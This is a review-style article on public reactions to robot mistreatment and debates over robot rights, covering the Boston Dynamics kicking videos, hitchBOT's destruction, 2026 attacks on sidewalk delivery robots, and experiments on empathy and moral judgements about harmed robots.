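# Public Opinion on Robot Mistreatment and Robot Rights

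## Why people might object to harming a robot, and how their views are measured

Robot mistreatment, or robot abuse, means kicking, hitting, damaging or destroying a robot, whether for an engineering test, for fun, in protest or in an experiment. Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers study how people react to it and whether those reactions amount to a belief in robot rights, which are moral or legal claims that the robot itself would hold, rather than its owner. Researchers generally assume that today's robots feel nothing, so the reactions need explaining.

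In February 2015 the American company Boston Dynamics released a video in which employees kicked Spot, a four-legged robot, to show that it could keep its balance. "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog, just seems wrong", one viewer commented. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, quotes the remark among several like it. "Just seems" gives no reason, and at least four different ones could lie behind it:

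- The kick wrongs the robot itself.
- The robot belongs to someone, and the kick damages that person's property.
- Cruelty to lifelike things coarsens the people who practise it, or upsets the people who see it.
- The robot has a place in human relationships, much as a pet does, and the kick violates that relationship.

A viewer who thinks the kick wrongs the robot is most of the way to robot rights already, since rights exist largely to protect their holders from such wrongs. An objection on the owner's behalf needs nothing of the kind. Scratching a parked car is wrong too, and nobody concludes that the car has a claim against the scratcher. Property also fits the Spot video badly, because Boston Dynamics was kicking its own robot. (It fits better with hitchBOT, the hitchhiking robot that vandals tore apart in Philadelphia later that year.)

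People can also object to cruelty without believing that the robot has rights. The animal rights organisation PETA said that it would not "lose sleep" over Spot, but that most reasonable people find "even the idea of such violence inappropriate", according to CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015). PETA objected to the violence without suggesting that Spot was its victim. The appeal to relationships is harder to classify, because some philosophers think that a robot can gain moral standing through its dealings with people. It could then have rights regardless of what it can feel.

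People do not always know which of these they mean. CNNMoney also quoted a Reddit user who knew that Spot was "not sentient" and still expected "a twinge of guilt after kicking it". That user's guilt cannot come from a belief that the kick hurts the robot.

### Moral patients, rights and perceived minds

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A dog is a moral patient, unlike a bicycle, because someone who starves a dog wrongs the dog as well as its owner. Moral concern for a robot is the view that its treatment matters for the robot's own sake. People can hold this view without believing that the robot has rights. For example, someone might feel that engineers should, for Spot's sake, kick it no more than a test requires, but still think that they may kick it.

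Moral rights hold whether or not the law recognises them. Many people think that animals have a moral right against cruelty, for example. A legal right exists because a legal system grants it, and its holder need not be a moral patient. Companies can own property and sign contracts even though they cannot feel pain. De Graaf and colleagues (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, point out that robots might receive legal rights in the same way, as a useful fiction that protects human interests. A person could therefore favour legal status for robots without feeling sympathy for them, or pity a kicked robot without wanting a new law.

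Psychologists use the term mind perception for how much mind people attribute to something. They usually measure it on two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). The viewer who wrote "Poor Spot!" was speaking as if Spot could feel. Another viewer, who warned that "The robot remembers" and predicted a robot uprising, attributed a lot of agency to the robot, though probably as a joke.

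People can attribute agency to a robot without attributing experience, the capacity to feel. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a review of 294 academic works, cite findings that people may see artificial entities as having high agency but little capacity to be wronged. Experience matters more than agency for the claim that kicking a robot wrongs it, because it is hard to say what a robot without feelings loses. But people sometimes react morally to machines even when they perceive no mind in them. Mamak (2022), in *Should Violence Against Robots Be Banned?*, cites a study by Lima and colleagues in which people recognised no mental state in automated agents but still assigned them responsibility and punishment.

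### Cruelty, onlookers and the analogy with animal law

The argument from cruelty goes back to Immanuel Kant. In a passage that Coeckelbergh quotes, Kant imagines an owner who has a working dog killed once it is no longer useful. Kant thought the owner breaches no duty to the dog but damages the humane qualities he needs in dealing with other people. The argument seems to apply to robots too, since it does not depend on what the dog can feel.

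Some objections to mistreating robots focus on the person who does it, and they vary in strength. Blay Whitby, an ethicist of technology, has warned that people who abuse robots may go on to harm humans, and compares the risk with that of violent video games. This is an empirical claim, and Mamak notes that many studies have failed to produce strong evidence that violent games lead players to harm people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow avoids this problem by arguing that cruelty to a robot reveals a bad character even if it never leads to anything else. Coeckelbergh considers this kind of argument, based on virtue, probably the strongest ethical case against mistreating robots. Its proponents still have to explain why kicking a robot dog is vicious when kicking a football is not. In *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (Monash Lens, 2023), Sparrow also describes a young woman kicking a robot in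 the head and suggests that some hostility may be a sign of healthy democracy where the authorities use robots to spy on people.

Mamak argues for banning public violence against robots solely because of its effect on onlookers. Polish law already punishes indecent acts in public with fines of up to 1,500 złoty, and restricts public swearing and drinking, although the same conduct is legal at home. If people find violence against robots similarly distressing to watch, Mamak argues, the law should, for consistency, restrict it too. Smashing a robot in private would stay legal, and the ban would not require giving robots any rights.

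Kate Darling, a robotics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a broader case in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), beginning with anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a non-human thing as if it had human traits. People tend to anthropomorphize robots that move on their own, even when the makers did not intend it. The US military once tested a mine-clearing robot that lost a leg each time it stepped on a mine and then dragged itself onward, until the colonel in charge stopped the exercise and called it inhumane. Companies build social robots to interact with people and deliberately encourage anthropomorphism by giving them cries, gestures and facial expressions.

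Darling concludes that people protect the animals they relate to. Bans on slaughter for meat in the United States have singled out horses, although biology gives no reason to treat horses differently from cows. Early campaigns to save the whales attracted little interest until the public heard recordings of whale song. Darling also concludes that people are willing to restrict owners to protect animals. A farmer, for example, may not mistreat even his own chickens. As people grow more attached to social robots, they may come to want similar protection for them, whether or not the robots can feel.

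This argument is plausible as a forecast but weaker as a justification, and Darling raises several of the difficulties herself. Many people would oppose protecting things that do not suffer, or object to basing any law on sentiment. Legislators would have to define a social robot, and a definition limited to robots designed to be social would exclude the mine-clearing machine. Protection would also limit what owners may do with their property and could discourage investment. The animal examples also differ from the robot case, because horses, whales and chickens can all suffer. Attachment may decide which feeling creatures get protection without being enough to protect a robot that feels nothing. In a later essay, *Do we love robots more than animals?*, Darling writes that robots suffer "no differently from a kitchen blender", and her main conclusion from people's kindness to robots is that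 people should treat animals much better.

### The relational view

Philosophers who ask whether something is a moral patient usually look at its properties. Coeckelbergh lays out the reasoning: all conscious entities have moral rights, this entity is conscious, therefore it has moral rights. People who deny rights to robots argue that robots have no rights because they aren't conscious. Few commentators dispute that a robot with the required properties would be a moral patient, but it is difficult to show that any robot has those properties. One could require only interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, but Coeckelbergh admits that most people would still call a robot that met this standard a machine that feels nothing when someone abuses it.

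Coeckelbergh and a fellow philosopher, David Gunkel, reject this whole procedure. They argue partly that nobody can directly observe another creature's mind, and that people have made terrible mistakes about whose treatment matters. Coeckelbergh gives slaves and animals as examples. The two philosophers also think the usual order of reasoning is backwards, because moral standing comes out of the way people live with an entity, talk about it and respond to it. Mamak quotes Gunkel as saying that people confer moral status "according to empirically observable, extrinsic relationships".

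Coeckelbergh argues that a robot's moral standing depends on how people collectively treat it, so one fond owner cannot make a vacuum cleaner into a moral patient. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's example of a banknote, which is money only because people collectively treat it as money. At present, most people speak of robots as things.

Critics answer that feelings towards a machine do not show that anyone can wrong it, since people also weep over characters in novels. Coeckelbergh addresses this objection while discussing art installations in which machines groan and appear to be in pain. He accepts that one may call the suffering "fake", but he doubts that anyone can be sure which suffering is real, even in humans and animals, so he thinks it better to err on the side of caution. He adds that calling a robot a mere machine is itself a rather distant way of relating to it.

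The appeal to caution brings back some of the reliance on a robot's properties that the relational view set out to avoid. Caution makes sense if the suffering might be real, and whether it is real depends on those properties. Coeckelbergh's own conclusion is much more modest than a list of rights. He asks people to be less certain about moral standing and more patient in assigning it.

Opinion polls bear directly on robots' moral standing if that standing depends on how people relate to robots, as the relational view holds. If it depends instead on robots' own properties, a poll in which nearly everyone pitied robots would be evidence only about people.

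### Why researchers began asking the public

Legal status for robots became a political question in February 2017, when the European Parliament (2017) adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to consider several ways of handling damage that robots cause. Most involved insurance or compensation funds. The last was to create, "in the long run", a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for making good the damage. Parliament added that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". The proposed status resembled corporate personhood more than animal protection and would not by itself have prohibited people from mistreating robots.

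The plan still provoked strong opposition. In March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter urging the Commission not to create such a status (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics signed it. They called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and warned that it could breach human rights (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). They also accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

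Lay people had little part in this debate. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) announced a public consultation on robotics, but it drew only 298 responses, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, and the findings the firm highlighted concerned data protection and a European regulator. Academic surveys were also scarce. Harris and Anthis found five papers with surveys on whether artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in the future, which they define broadly to include rights. Agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%, but the surveys worded their questions differently and sampled different groups, from students to members of the World Transhumanist Association, so these figures are weak evidence of what the general public thought. De Graaf and colleagues complained that the debate had gone on without reliable data on public opinion, and ran a survey on specific rights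 to supply some.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Comments on a real incident show which words people use when a video upsets them and no researcher has prompted them. But the comments cannot be used to estimate what share of the public objects, or on which grounds, because people choose whether to comment, viewers who felt nothing rarely do, and journalists select which comments to report.

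Experimenters can hold the act constant and change the victim. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed participants 16 video clips to compare abuse of a human with identical abuse of a robot. Participants rated how morally acceptable, violent and abusive each action was, and how far the person intended harm. These ratings can't be used to tell whom participants think the act wrongs. A participant who rates a kick as unacceptable may be thinking of the robot, its owner, or the character of the person kicking. Other researchers record how long people hesitate before striking a robot, or how their brains respond to pictures of a robot hand in danger. These measures rely less on self-report, but they measure reluctance or empathy, not judgements about rights.

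Researchers ask about rights directly only in surveys, where the wording matters a lot. De Graaf and colleagues adapted much of their list of rights from human rights treaties and changed terms that sounded too biological, so that food became energy and health became updates and maintenance. They also chose "abuse" over "torture". Respondents have to imagine future robots, and each may imagine something different. They give up nothing by agreeing that robots have a right not to suffer abuse, and someone who only dislikes watching cruelty could agree as readily as someone who believes that the robot itself can be wronged.

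## Public reactions to real incidents: kicked robots, hitchBOT and delivery robots

### Boston Dynamics and the kicked robots

In the February 2015 video "Introducing Spot", the 160-pound robot walks through an office, climbs concrete stairs and crosses a patch of forest. Two Spots also run up a hill while one jostles the other. People also kick the robot to test its balance, since a legged robot has to cope with slips and collisions. SiliconANGLE's *Meet Spot* (2015) found the demonstration understandable but noted that many viewers on social media winced. Spot staggers sideways and catches itself much as a real dog or deer would, which demonstrates its balance but also makes the kick hard to watch.

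Some of the early complaints were about the people in the video. Reddit users called their behavior "rude", and CNNMoney remarked on how gleefully the employees smiled. PETA's statement was milder than headlines saying the group had "slammed" the video. It began by pointing out that PETA deals with actual animal abuse every day, then said it is "far better to kick a four-legged robot than a real dog". PETA also claimed that most reasonable people dislike even the idea of such violence, but cited only the online comments as evidence.

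A second video, of the humanoid robot Atlas, set off another round of reactions. In it, an employee knocks a box out of Atlas's hands with a hockey stick, and later someone pushes the robot over from behind to show how it gets up. The video appeared in February 2016, though some accounts date it to 2015. Digital Trends' *The latest Boston Dynamics video has inspired tons of ‘Robot Lives Matter’*, written about a week after the release, supports the 2016 date by placing the kicking of Spot in the previous year.

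Much of the protest over Atlas was a joke. One YouTuber gave the robot a voice and had it narrate its first day at work. Another, Greg Killian, edited footage of the kicks and shoves into a parody of an animal charity's appeal, on behalf of an "American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Androids". The video had 680,000 views when Digital Trends wrote about it, and Killian was selling T-shirts. Digital Trends called the whole robot-protection movement "entirely satirical". A count of 2016 posts demanding an end to robot abuse would therefore include many that weren't serious. The parodies suggest that viewers recognised the impulse to pity Atlas, since the joke depends on it, but also that many found the impulse silly.

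Other viewers worried more about what the robots might do to people. In The Conversation, researchers described their study of 88,970 tweets about Spot and its predecessors, posted between 2007 and 2020. "Terrifying", "war" and "doomed" stood out among the negative words, and people repeatedly mentioned the military and the Terminator films. Still, positive tweets outnumbered negative ones in 103 of 117 months, according to automated scoring that often counted sarcasm ("Great, just great") as praise. In February 2018, when Boston Dynamics released a video of two Spots getting through a closed door, 35.5% of tweets were negative and 28.0% were positive. Robert Playter, the company's chief executive, dismissed the negative reactions as "fiction" that grew out of stories about rogue robots.

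The negative score mixes fear of Spot with any pity for it, so the study can't show how many people objected to the kicks. Küster and colleagues later questioned viewers directly in an experiment with Boston Dynamics videos.

### hitchBOT

The kicks did Spot no lasting damage, and its owner had ordered them. Reactions to hitchBOT are better evidence of how people feel about real violence, because strangers destroyed it.

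A small group of Canadian researchers built hitchBOT in 2014 as both an art project and a social experiment. It was about the size of a five-year-old child, with a plastic bin for a body, foam pool noodles for arms and legs, rubber boots, and a face made of LED screens. It could hold a simple conversation and report its location, but it could not travel by itself and relied on strangers for lifts. Strangers took it more than 10,000 kilometres across Canada, from Halifax to Victoria, in 26 days and without damage. It gained more than 35,000 Twitter followers. In 2015 a twin travelled around Germany and the Netherlands, then set out from Marblehead, Massachusetts, on 17 July to cross the United States. Vandals in Philadelphia destroyed it on 1 or 2 August (accounts differ), after only 500 kilometres.

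Fraser, Zeller and colleagues, in *How do we feel when a robot dies?* (2019), used Twitter to measure the reaction. Two of the five authors, Frauke Zeller and David Harris Smith, had created hitchBOT. The team collected 188,082 tweets that mentioned the robot's account from May 2014 to November 2015. They kept 63,632 after removing plain retweets, exact duplicates, hitchBOT's own tweets (which a human wrote) and tweets in languages other than English, French, German and Dutch.

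They then looked up the words in two crowdsourced lexicons, word lists built from many people's ratings. The first marks whether a word is associated with each of eight basic emotions, such as anger, joy or trust. The second gives each word a valence score from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). They counted only the words that appear in both lists, about 16% of the total, and compared tweets from before and after the destruction.

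Anger words were 4.7 times as frequent afterwards, disgust words 3.8 times and sadness words 3.6 times, while words expressing joy and anticipation became less frequent. Mean valence dropped from 0.67 to 0.55. People used "murder" 413 times, "kill" 360 times and "shame" 214 times. Fraser and colleagues concluded that Twitter users saw the vandals' actions as morally corrupt, with an intensity that seems out of proportion to mere property damage.

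The method has trouble supporting so much. Consider how it handles one tweet that the researchers quote, "hitchhiking not safe for robots either in us":

1. The program splits the tweet into separate words and throws out very common ones.
2. It keeps the words that both lexicons contain and looks up each one alone.
3. "Safe" goes with trust, so the tweet raises the percentage of trust words, although the writer meant that people could not be trusted. The "not" has no effect.

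The program also cannot connect a word with what it describes, so it would count "safe" the same way in a tweet about a road. Sarcastic tweets are miscounted too. "Welcome to the city of brotherly love", a bitter reference to Philadelphia's nickname, adds to the trust score. Fraser and colleagues noticed that trust words became slightly more frequent after the destruction, and traced the increase to tweets like these. They acknowledge all three weaknesses.

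People need unpleasant words to report an unpleasant event, which is a more serious problem for their conclusion. "Destroyed" is by far the most common of the strongly negative words, with 3,061 uses, more than seven times as many as "murder". Even someone who passed on the news without any feeling would have pulled the average down. "Murder" appears in at most one in a hundred of the 45,287 tweets posted after the destruction. Those tweets also make up 71% of the sample although they cover only the last three and a half months, so many of the people who posted them had probably never tweeted about hitchBOT before. The figures therefore compare two different groups of people rather than tracking how one group of fans' feelings changed.

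The individual tweets are more informative. Some people mourned hitchBOT as equipment, regretting the end of a "long, successful experiment in trust", while others mourned "poor little hitchy". A minority celebrated. One was glad to be rid of "roadside trash". Another wrote that hitchBOT "was a smug bastard and deserved to die", giving it a gender and a personality but denying that anyone had wronged it. The lexicon method classes "die" as strongly negative, along with the mourners' words. Evidently, people can anthropomorphize a robot without feeling moral concern for it, or the reverse, though Fraser and colleagues warn that these examples are anecdotes and that nobody had coded the tweets to see how common each attitude was.

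Many of these tweets probably expressed real moral anger, but it need not have been on hitchBOT's behalf. The vandals had ruined an experiment in kindness that people in three other countries had helped along, and one tweet asked what America had done. Someone could find this shameful, and much worse than a broken window, out of concern for the researchers, hitchBOT's followers or Philadelphia's reputation.

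### Affectionate language and moral standing

An older study did code what people wrote, and found that they expressed affection far more often than moral claims. In 2003, Batya Friedman and colleagues analysed 3,119 posts from online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog. According to Fraser and colleagues, most users described AIBO as lifelike, as having mental states and as a companion, but only 12% said it had moral standing, such as a right not to be mistreated. Some posts did express outrage, for example when someone threw an AIBO into the garbage on live television. Friedman and colleagues thought AIBO evoked feelings "as if AIBO were alive", not that owners literally believed it was.

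The 12% counts only users who wrote that AIBO had moral standing. Nobody asked the others, and some may have agreed without having a reason to say so. But users fond enough of a robot dog to discuss it in their spare time were probably more sympathetic than the general public.

Carter, Reig and colleagues, in *Death of a Robot* (2020), studied mourning for robots that nobody had attacked. They collected tweets about NASA's Mars rover Opportunity and the home robots Jibo and Kuri, all of which had stopped working or gone out of production. For comparison, they collected tweets about three dead celebrities, three famous animals and the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral. They removed names and other clues, then asked 354 people in the United States and Canada to guess whether each tweet was about a human, a robot, an animal, an object or something else. They also counted particular words in a larger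 set of tweets.

| Subject of the tweets | Guesses of "human" | Tweets with "R.I.P." or "rest in peace" |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Miller (rapper) | 94% | 60% |
| Grumpy Cat | 76% | 52% |
| Opportunity | 63% | 9% |
| Notre-Dame | 54% | 0.4% |
| Jibo | 45% | 5% |
| Kuri | 38% | 4% |

Readers thought most of the tweets about the rover Opportunity were about a person. Of 1,496 tweets from its mourners that contained "you", 73% addressed the rover itself and 11% addressed NASA and its staff. Carter and colleagues conclude that people treat robots as something between living and non-living things.

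Readers mistook tweets about the burning cathedral for tweets about a human more often than they did tweets about Jibo or Kuri, two robots built to be sociable. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a fire wrongs a cathedral. People seem to use much the same language for any loss that matters to them, and readers who see grief with the names removed tend to guess that someone has died. "R.I.P." separates the groups much better, and people rarely wrote it for robots. These results weaken the inference from "murder" and "poor little hitchy" to a belief that hitchBOT could be wronged. Anger does distinguish the hitchBOT case from Opportunity's, since hitchBOT's had a culprit, but people also get angry at arsonists without believing that the building was wronged.

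### Delivery robots in 2026

About 5,000 small wheeled robots now carry restaurant orders along sidewalks in the United States, according to an analyst quoted in *A robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (Rubin, 2026). Most trips pass without incident, but people in several cities have attacked the robots over the past year. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded one and beat it, and a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves tipping a robot over and slamming it on the sidewalk. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", drew nearly 2.5 million views.

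Nobody knows how common such attacks are. Rubin reports few arrests and few statistics, partly because a damaged robot cannot report an attack to the police. In Philadelphia, where Uber Eats began using robots from the company Avride on 10 March, videos soon showed residents kicking them, sitting on them and covering them with graffiti. Cuffe (2026), in *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder*, reports that the fleet has only about a dozen robots on a given day, each making about ten trips.

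Explanations of the attackers' motives are mostly guesses. Eunisses Hernandez, a Los Angeles councilwoman whose district has many of the robots, thinks that people resent corporations and the advance of AI, and that a delivery robot is the closest they get to either. "People feel left behind," she told Rubin. Others complain about robots on the sidewalk, as robots have blocked ambulances, got in the way of pedestrians and collided with vehicles. Rubin suggests that some attackers may just enjoy hitting something that can't hit back.

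Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired communications professor, has repeatedly explained why she blocks delivery robots in Philadelphia. She says she is protesting against "corporations that displace human delivery workers", and claims a First Amendment right to do so. For months she had stood in front of the robots whenever she met one, and on 14 October she was arrested for it. PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026) reports that officers asked her to step aside and arrested her for disorderly conduct after she repeatedly refused. Blocking a robot delays a delivery but doesn't damage the machine, so it is not robot mistreatment, and a person could approve of Marvin's protest while condemning the men in Sacramento.

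Marvin laughed as she told Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, that she had thought she had "more rights than the robot". Her remark is a good complaint about whose use of the sidewalk the police protect, but the arrest did not treat the robot as a holder of rights. The police charged her with an offence against public order, and the interests at stake were those of the companies, the customer and other people on the street.

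Ali Kashani, chief executive of Serve Robotics, says that vandalism and public acceptance were "very top of mind" when the company designed its robots, which have round white eyes and human names on their sides. The industry has kept growing despite the attacks. A week after Marvin's arrest, Avride announced that its Philadelphia robots would also deliver for Grubhub and the food-hall chain Wonder. Serve has since moved into three neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

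Some onlookers sympathise with the robots. Jag Gonzalez found a delivery robot lying face down in downtown Los Angeles and set it upright. It was not the first robot Gonzalez had rescued. Three hours later, Gonzalez saw a man kicking the same robot and tried to stop him. The man crouched, looked into its LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again. He spoke to the robot as if it could hear him, much like the tweeter who called hitchBOT smug.

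Gonzalez is one person, however, and the reports do not establish that the public as a whole sided with the robots. The 2.5 million views of the Sacramento video could have come from people who cheered, were appalled or were bored. Bystanders called the police on Marvin, but they may have done so to get the sidewalk cleared. Some press coverage openly sided against the robots. *Philadelphia Is Holding the Line on Robot Resistance as Woman Gets Arrested* (Dellinger, 2026) jokingly treats Marvin as a hero and the destruction of hitchBOT as an earlier victory in the same war.

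In 2015, hitchBOT was a single robot in an art project that made nobody any money and could not travel without help, whereas the delivery robots are a commercial fleet, backed by investors such as Nvidia and Uber, that takes up space and may take jobs. Both kinds of robot have faces, and Serve's robots have names, so friendly design alone does not seem to win people over. If people had objected to the attack on hitchBOT purely for the robot's sake, its owner and purpose should have mattered little, and attacks on delivery robots would probably cause a similar outcry. The apparent lack of one suggests that much of the sympathy in 2015 was for the project. This conclusion is tentative because attitudes to AI have changed considerably in eleven years, and because Fraser and colleagues measured tweets that mentioned hitchBOT by its account name, while the evidence from 2026 comes from reporters'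 interviews and viral clips.

Philadelphia may provide a fairer comparison. An artist there has built a pink, potato-like robot as a friendlier alternative to the commercial machines. *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* (Byrne, 2026) describes it meeting an Uber Eats robot on a sidewalk in Old City. The two robots share the same streets in the same year, but they differ in looks as well as ownership.

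## Experiments on watching and harming robots

Experiments allow fairer comparisons than real incidents because researchers decide who sees which robot. If they randomly assign people to watch different videos, they can attribute differences in people's answers to the videos.

Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) used real Boston Dynamics clips in *I saw it on YouTube!*. They showed each of 160 people, recruited online, one video. Four of the videos formed a two-by-two design, in which a person either harmed the robot or left it alone, and the robot was either the dog-like Spot or the humanoid Atlas. In the unharmed clips the robots demonstrated their abilities, with Spot opening a door. In the harmed clips a person hit the robots, for example with a hockey stick, while the robots were trying to do a task. The study used a fifth video, of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, only to compare how familiar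 and how unsettling people found the robots, and how they felt about AI afterwards.

Viewers of Spot and Atlas rated several things from 1 to 7:

- **Mind:** the robot's experience (seven items, such as fear and pleasure), agency (seven items, such as planning and remembering), consciousness and capacity for pain.
- **Moral patiency:** whether people should treat the robot with compassion and fairness, and whether it deserves protection from harm.
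- **Wrongness:** how wrong or right the person's behaviour was. Only viewers of the harmed robots answered this.

### Does harm make a robot seem to have a mind?

Küster and colleagues expected viewers to see more mind in the harmed robots because of the harm-made mind effect, in which people attribute more mind to an entity when they see someone deliberately harm it. Ward, Olsen and Wegner reported the effect in 2013 for robots, corpses and patients in a vegetative state. The usual explanation is that people think of a moral wrong as involving one mind that intends the harm and another that suffers it, so when they see an obvious wrongdoer, they assume there is a victim who can suffer. Swiderska and Küster write in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* that the effect reverses when the victim is fully conscious.

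The YouTube videos did not produce the effect. Harm made no overall difference to perceived mind, and viewers rated Spot as less conscious when someone was harming it. The unharmed Spot got the highest consciousness rating. Küster and colleagues think opening a door impressed people more than a human shape did. That seems plausible, but it complicates the test. One group saw Spot succeed at something surprising and the other saw a person getting in its way, so the lower rating may have little to do with harm. Hardly anyone thought either robot could feel pain, with average ratings of 1.75 for Spot and 1.50 for Atlas, where 1 is the lowest possible score.

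Other experiments have found the effect for robots, including *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020), which used illustrated scenes instead of real footage. The results may differ because Boston Dynamics employees are visibly testing a product. If people infer a victim only when they see a wrongdoer, they may not infer one when an engineer with a hockey stick doesn't seem to be doing wrong. The harm-made mind therefore has some support in constructed scenes, but it may not explain why people pity the robots in viral videos.

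The moral patiency ratings followed a different pattern. Viewers thought the harmed Atlas deserved more compassion and protection than either the unharmed Atlas or the harmed Spot, while harming Spot made no significant difference to its ratings. Since viewers had rated Spot as more conscious overall, Küster and colleagues suggest that people do not base moral standing on consciousness, and they take this as support for the relational view, which Gunkel defends. This support is weak because the difference in consciousness came from the unharmed videos. Viewers rated the two harmed robots as about equally conscious, and their greater protectiveness toward Atlas does not show whether relationships played a part.

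### How wrong do people think it is?

On the wrongness scale, 1 meant "definitely wrong" and 7 meant "definitely right". The average was 3.13 for harming Atlas and 3.91 for harming Spot. The midpoint is 4, so on average, viewers rated harming Atlas as slightly wrong and harming Spot as neither right nor wrong.

These ratings are much milder than the online outcry over the Spot video, but the participants, unlike the commenters, had to answer even if they felt nothing. Individual ratings varied a lot (standard deviations of 1.68 and 1.44), so some participants probably felt much as the commenters did. Viewers may also have different reasons for a rating near 4. One may excuse the blows as a test, while another may think that right and wrong don't apply to machines.

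Judging from the published statistics, only about 65 people rated wrongness, and 129 took part in the two-by-two comparison, fewer than the 172 the researchers had calculated they needed. The difference between Atlas and Spot was barely statistically significant (p = .048) and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' gender (p = .060), so it could easily be chance. The finding that average ratings were close to neutral is more reliable, because with about 30 viewers per robot the averages are unlikely to be off by much more than half a point. The clips differed in length, setting and task as well as in harm.

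Bartneck and Keijsers found stronger disapproval, using footage that avoids the problem of mismatched videos. It came from a 2019 spoof by the studio Corridor Digital in which engineers insult an Atlas robot, kick it and eventually shoot at it. The studio had filmed a human actor taking the abuse and then drawn a computer-generated robot over him, so the same scenes exist with a human victim and with a robot victim. Each participant watched 14 clips of either the human or the robot being abused, and rated how acceptable the behaviour was from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required").

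The average rating was 2.40 for the human and 2.53 for the robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not significant, but that is too little evidence for Bartneck and Keijsers's conclusion that participants considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human. A small difference could have gone undetected among 127 people, and when the researchers put back 39 participants they had excluded for recognising the video or finding it unrealistic, the gap widened to 0.20 and came closer to significance (p = .076). A score of 2.40 is also oddly lenient for clips in which someone shoots at a man. Some viewers of the human version may have assumed that they were watching actors, which would have made the abuse seem less serious and brought the two scores closer together.

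Still, these participants fairly clearly disapproved of abusing a robot, while those who watched the Boston Dynamics clips mostly did not. The two scales have different labels, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But people may also judge the same kick more harshly when it isn't part of a test, and the spoof's engineers are cruel for no good reason.

The participants also watched two clips in which the victim fights back. They rated this more acceptable from the human (3.74) than from the robot (2.99), even though the movements were identical. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. They compare this with a study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, in which children saw an experimenter shut a protesting humanoid robot in a closet. Among the 15-year-olds, a narrow majority objected to locking the robot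 away or crushing it, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it.

### What do people feel?

The evidence for pity is more consistent. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013) showed people two videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, one with a person being friendly to it and one with a person "torturing" it. Participants were more physically aroused during the torture video, reported more negative and fewer positive feelings afterwards, and expressed concern for the robot. Some participants had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, but this made no difference to their reactions.

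Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* describes an experiment with 40 volunteers in which the toy robot Pleo cried and made choking noises when a person hurt it. Those noises may have caused much of the distress, since people can find a recording of crying unpleasant without believing anyone is in pain. A later experiment with 62 viewers and the same kind of toy again found more negative feelings after the torture video, and also differences in facial expression.

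*Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* describes two larger online experiments in which people also felt more empathy for a robot when they saw it in a harmful situation. The experiments had 559 and 396 participants, according to the dissertation of Grundke, who worked on the project. Empathy made people like the robot more, but seeing it harmed also separately lowered their evaluation of it.

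The newest evidence includes a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, and Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, describe what is almost certainly one experiment, since the number of participants (201), their average age and the gender split all match. Each person watched about 35 seconds of someone abusing one of three robots. Higher numbers mean more of the quality or feeling:

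| Robot and treatment | Seemed human | Anger | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider: a person breaks off its legs one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Twofoot: people kick and push it over | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Unitree humanoid: people hit, shove and taunt it | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 |

People were angrier about the two-legged robots, although the Spider suffered the worst damage. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the robots' human likeness, but viewers may also have been angry because the abusers laughed at the two-legged robots. The experiment included no video of an unharmed robot for comparison, so it cannot show how much anger the abuse itself caused. Measures of anger also gave conflicting results. Software that read participants' faces through their webcams detected the most anger in people watching Twofoot and almost none in those watching the humanoid, who had reported feeling just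 as angry.

In their written answers, participants often separated their feelings from their moral judgement. One person who watched the Spider wrote, "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it." Many who condemned the treatment of the two-legged robots criticised the abusers' character, and one asked whether someone who bullies a machine would also bully a child.

Which robot people saw also affected their views on the law. Yang and colleagues divided participants by how much more weight they gave to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. In the half with the smaller difference, those who saw the Spider opposed special protection and regarded robots as their owners' property. Among the 68 who saw a two-legged robot, roughly 40% supported some protection. If half a minute of video can change people's answers this much, many probably had no settled opinion about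 protecting robots.

### What do people do?

When researchers ask people to harm a robot themselves, most of them do it. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, copied Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed that they were giving another person electric shocks. Here, the volunteers taught word pairs to a robot:

1. Each time the robot made a mistake, the participant gave it a shock, 15 volts stronger than the last.
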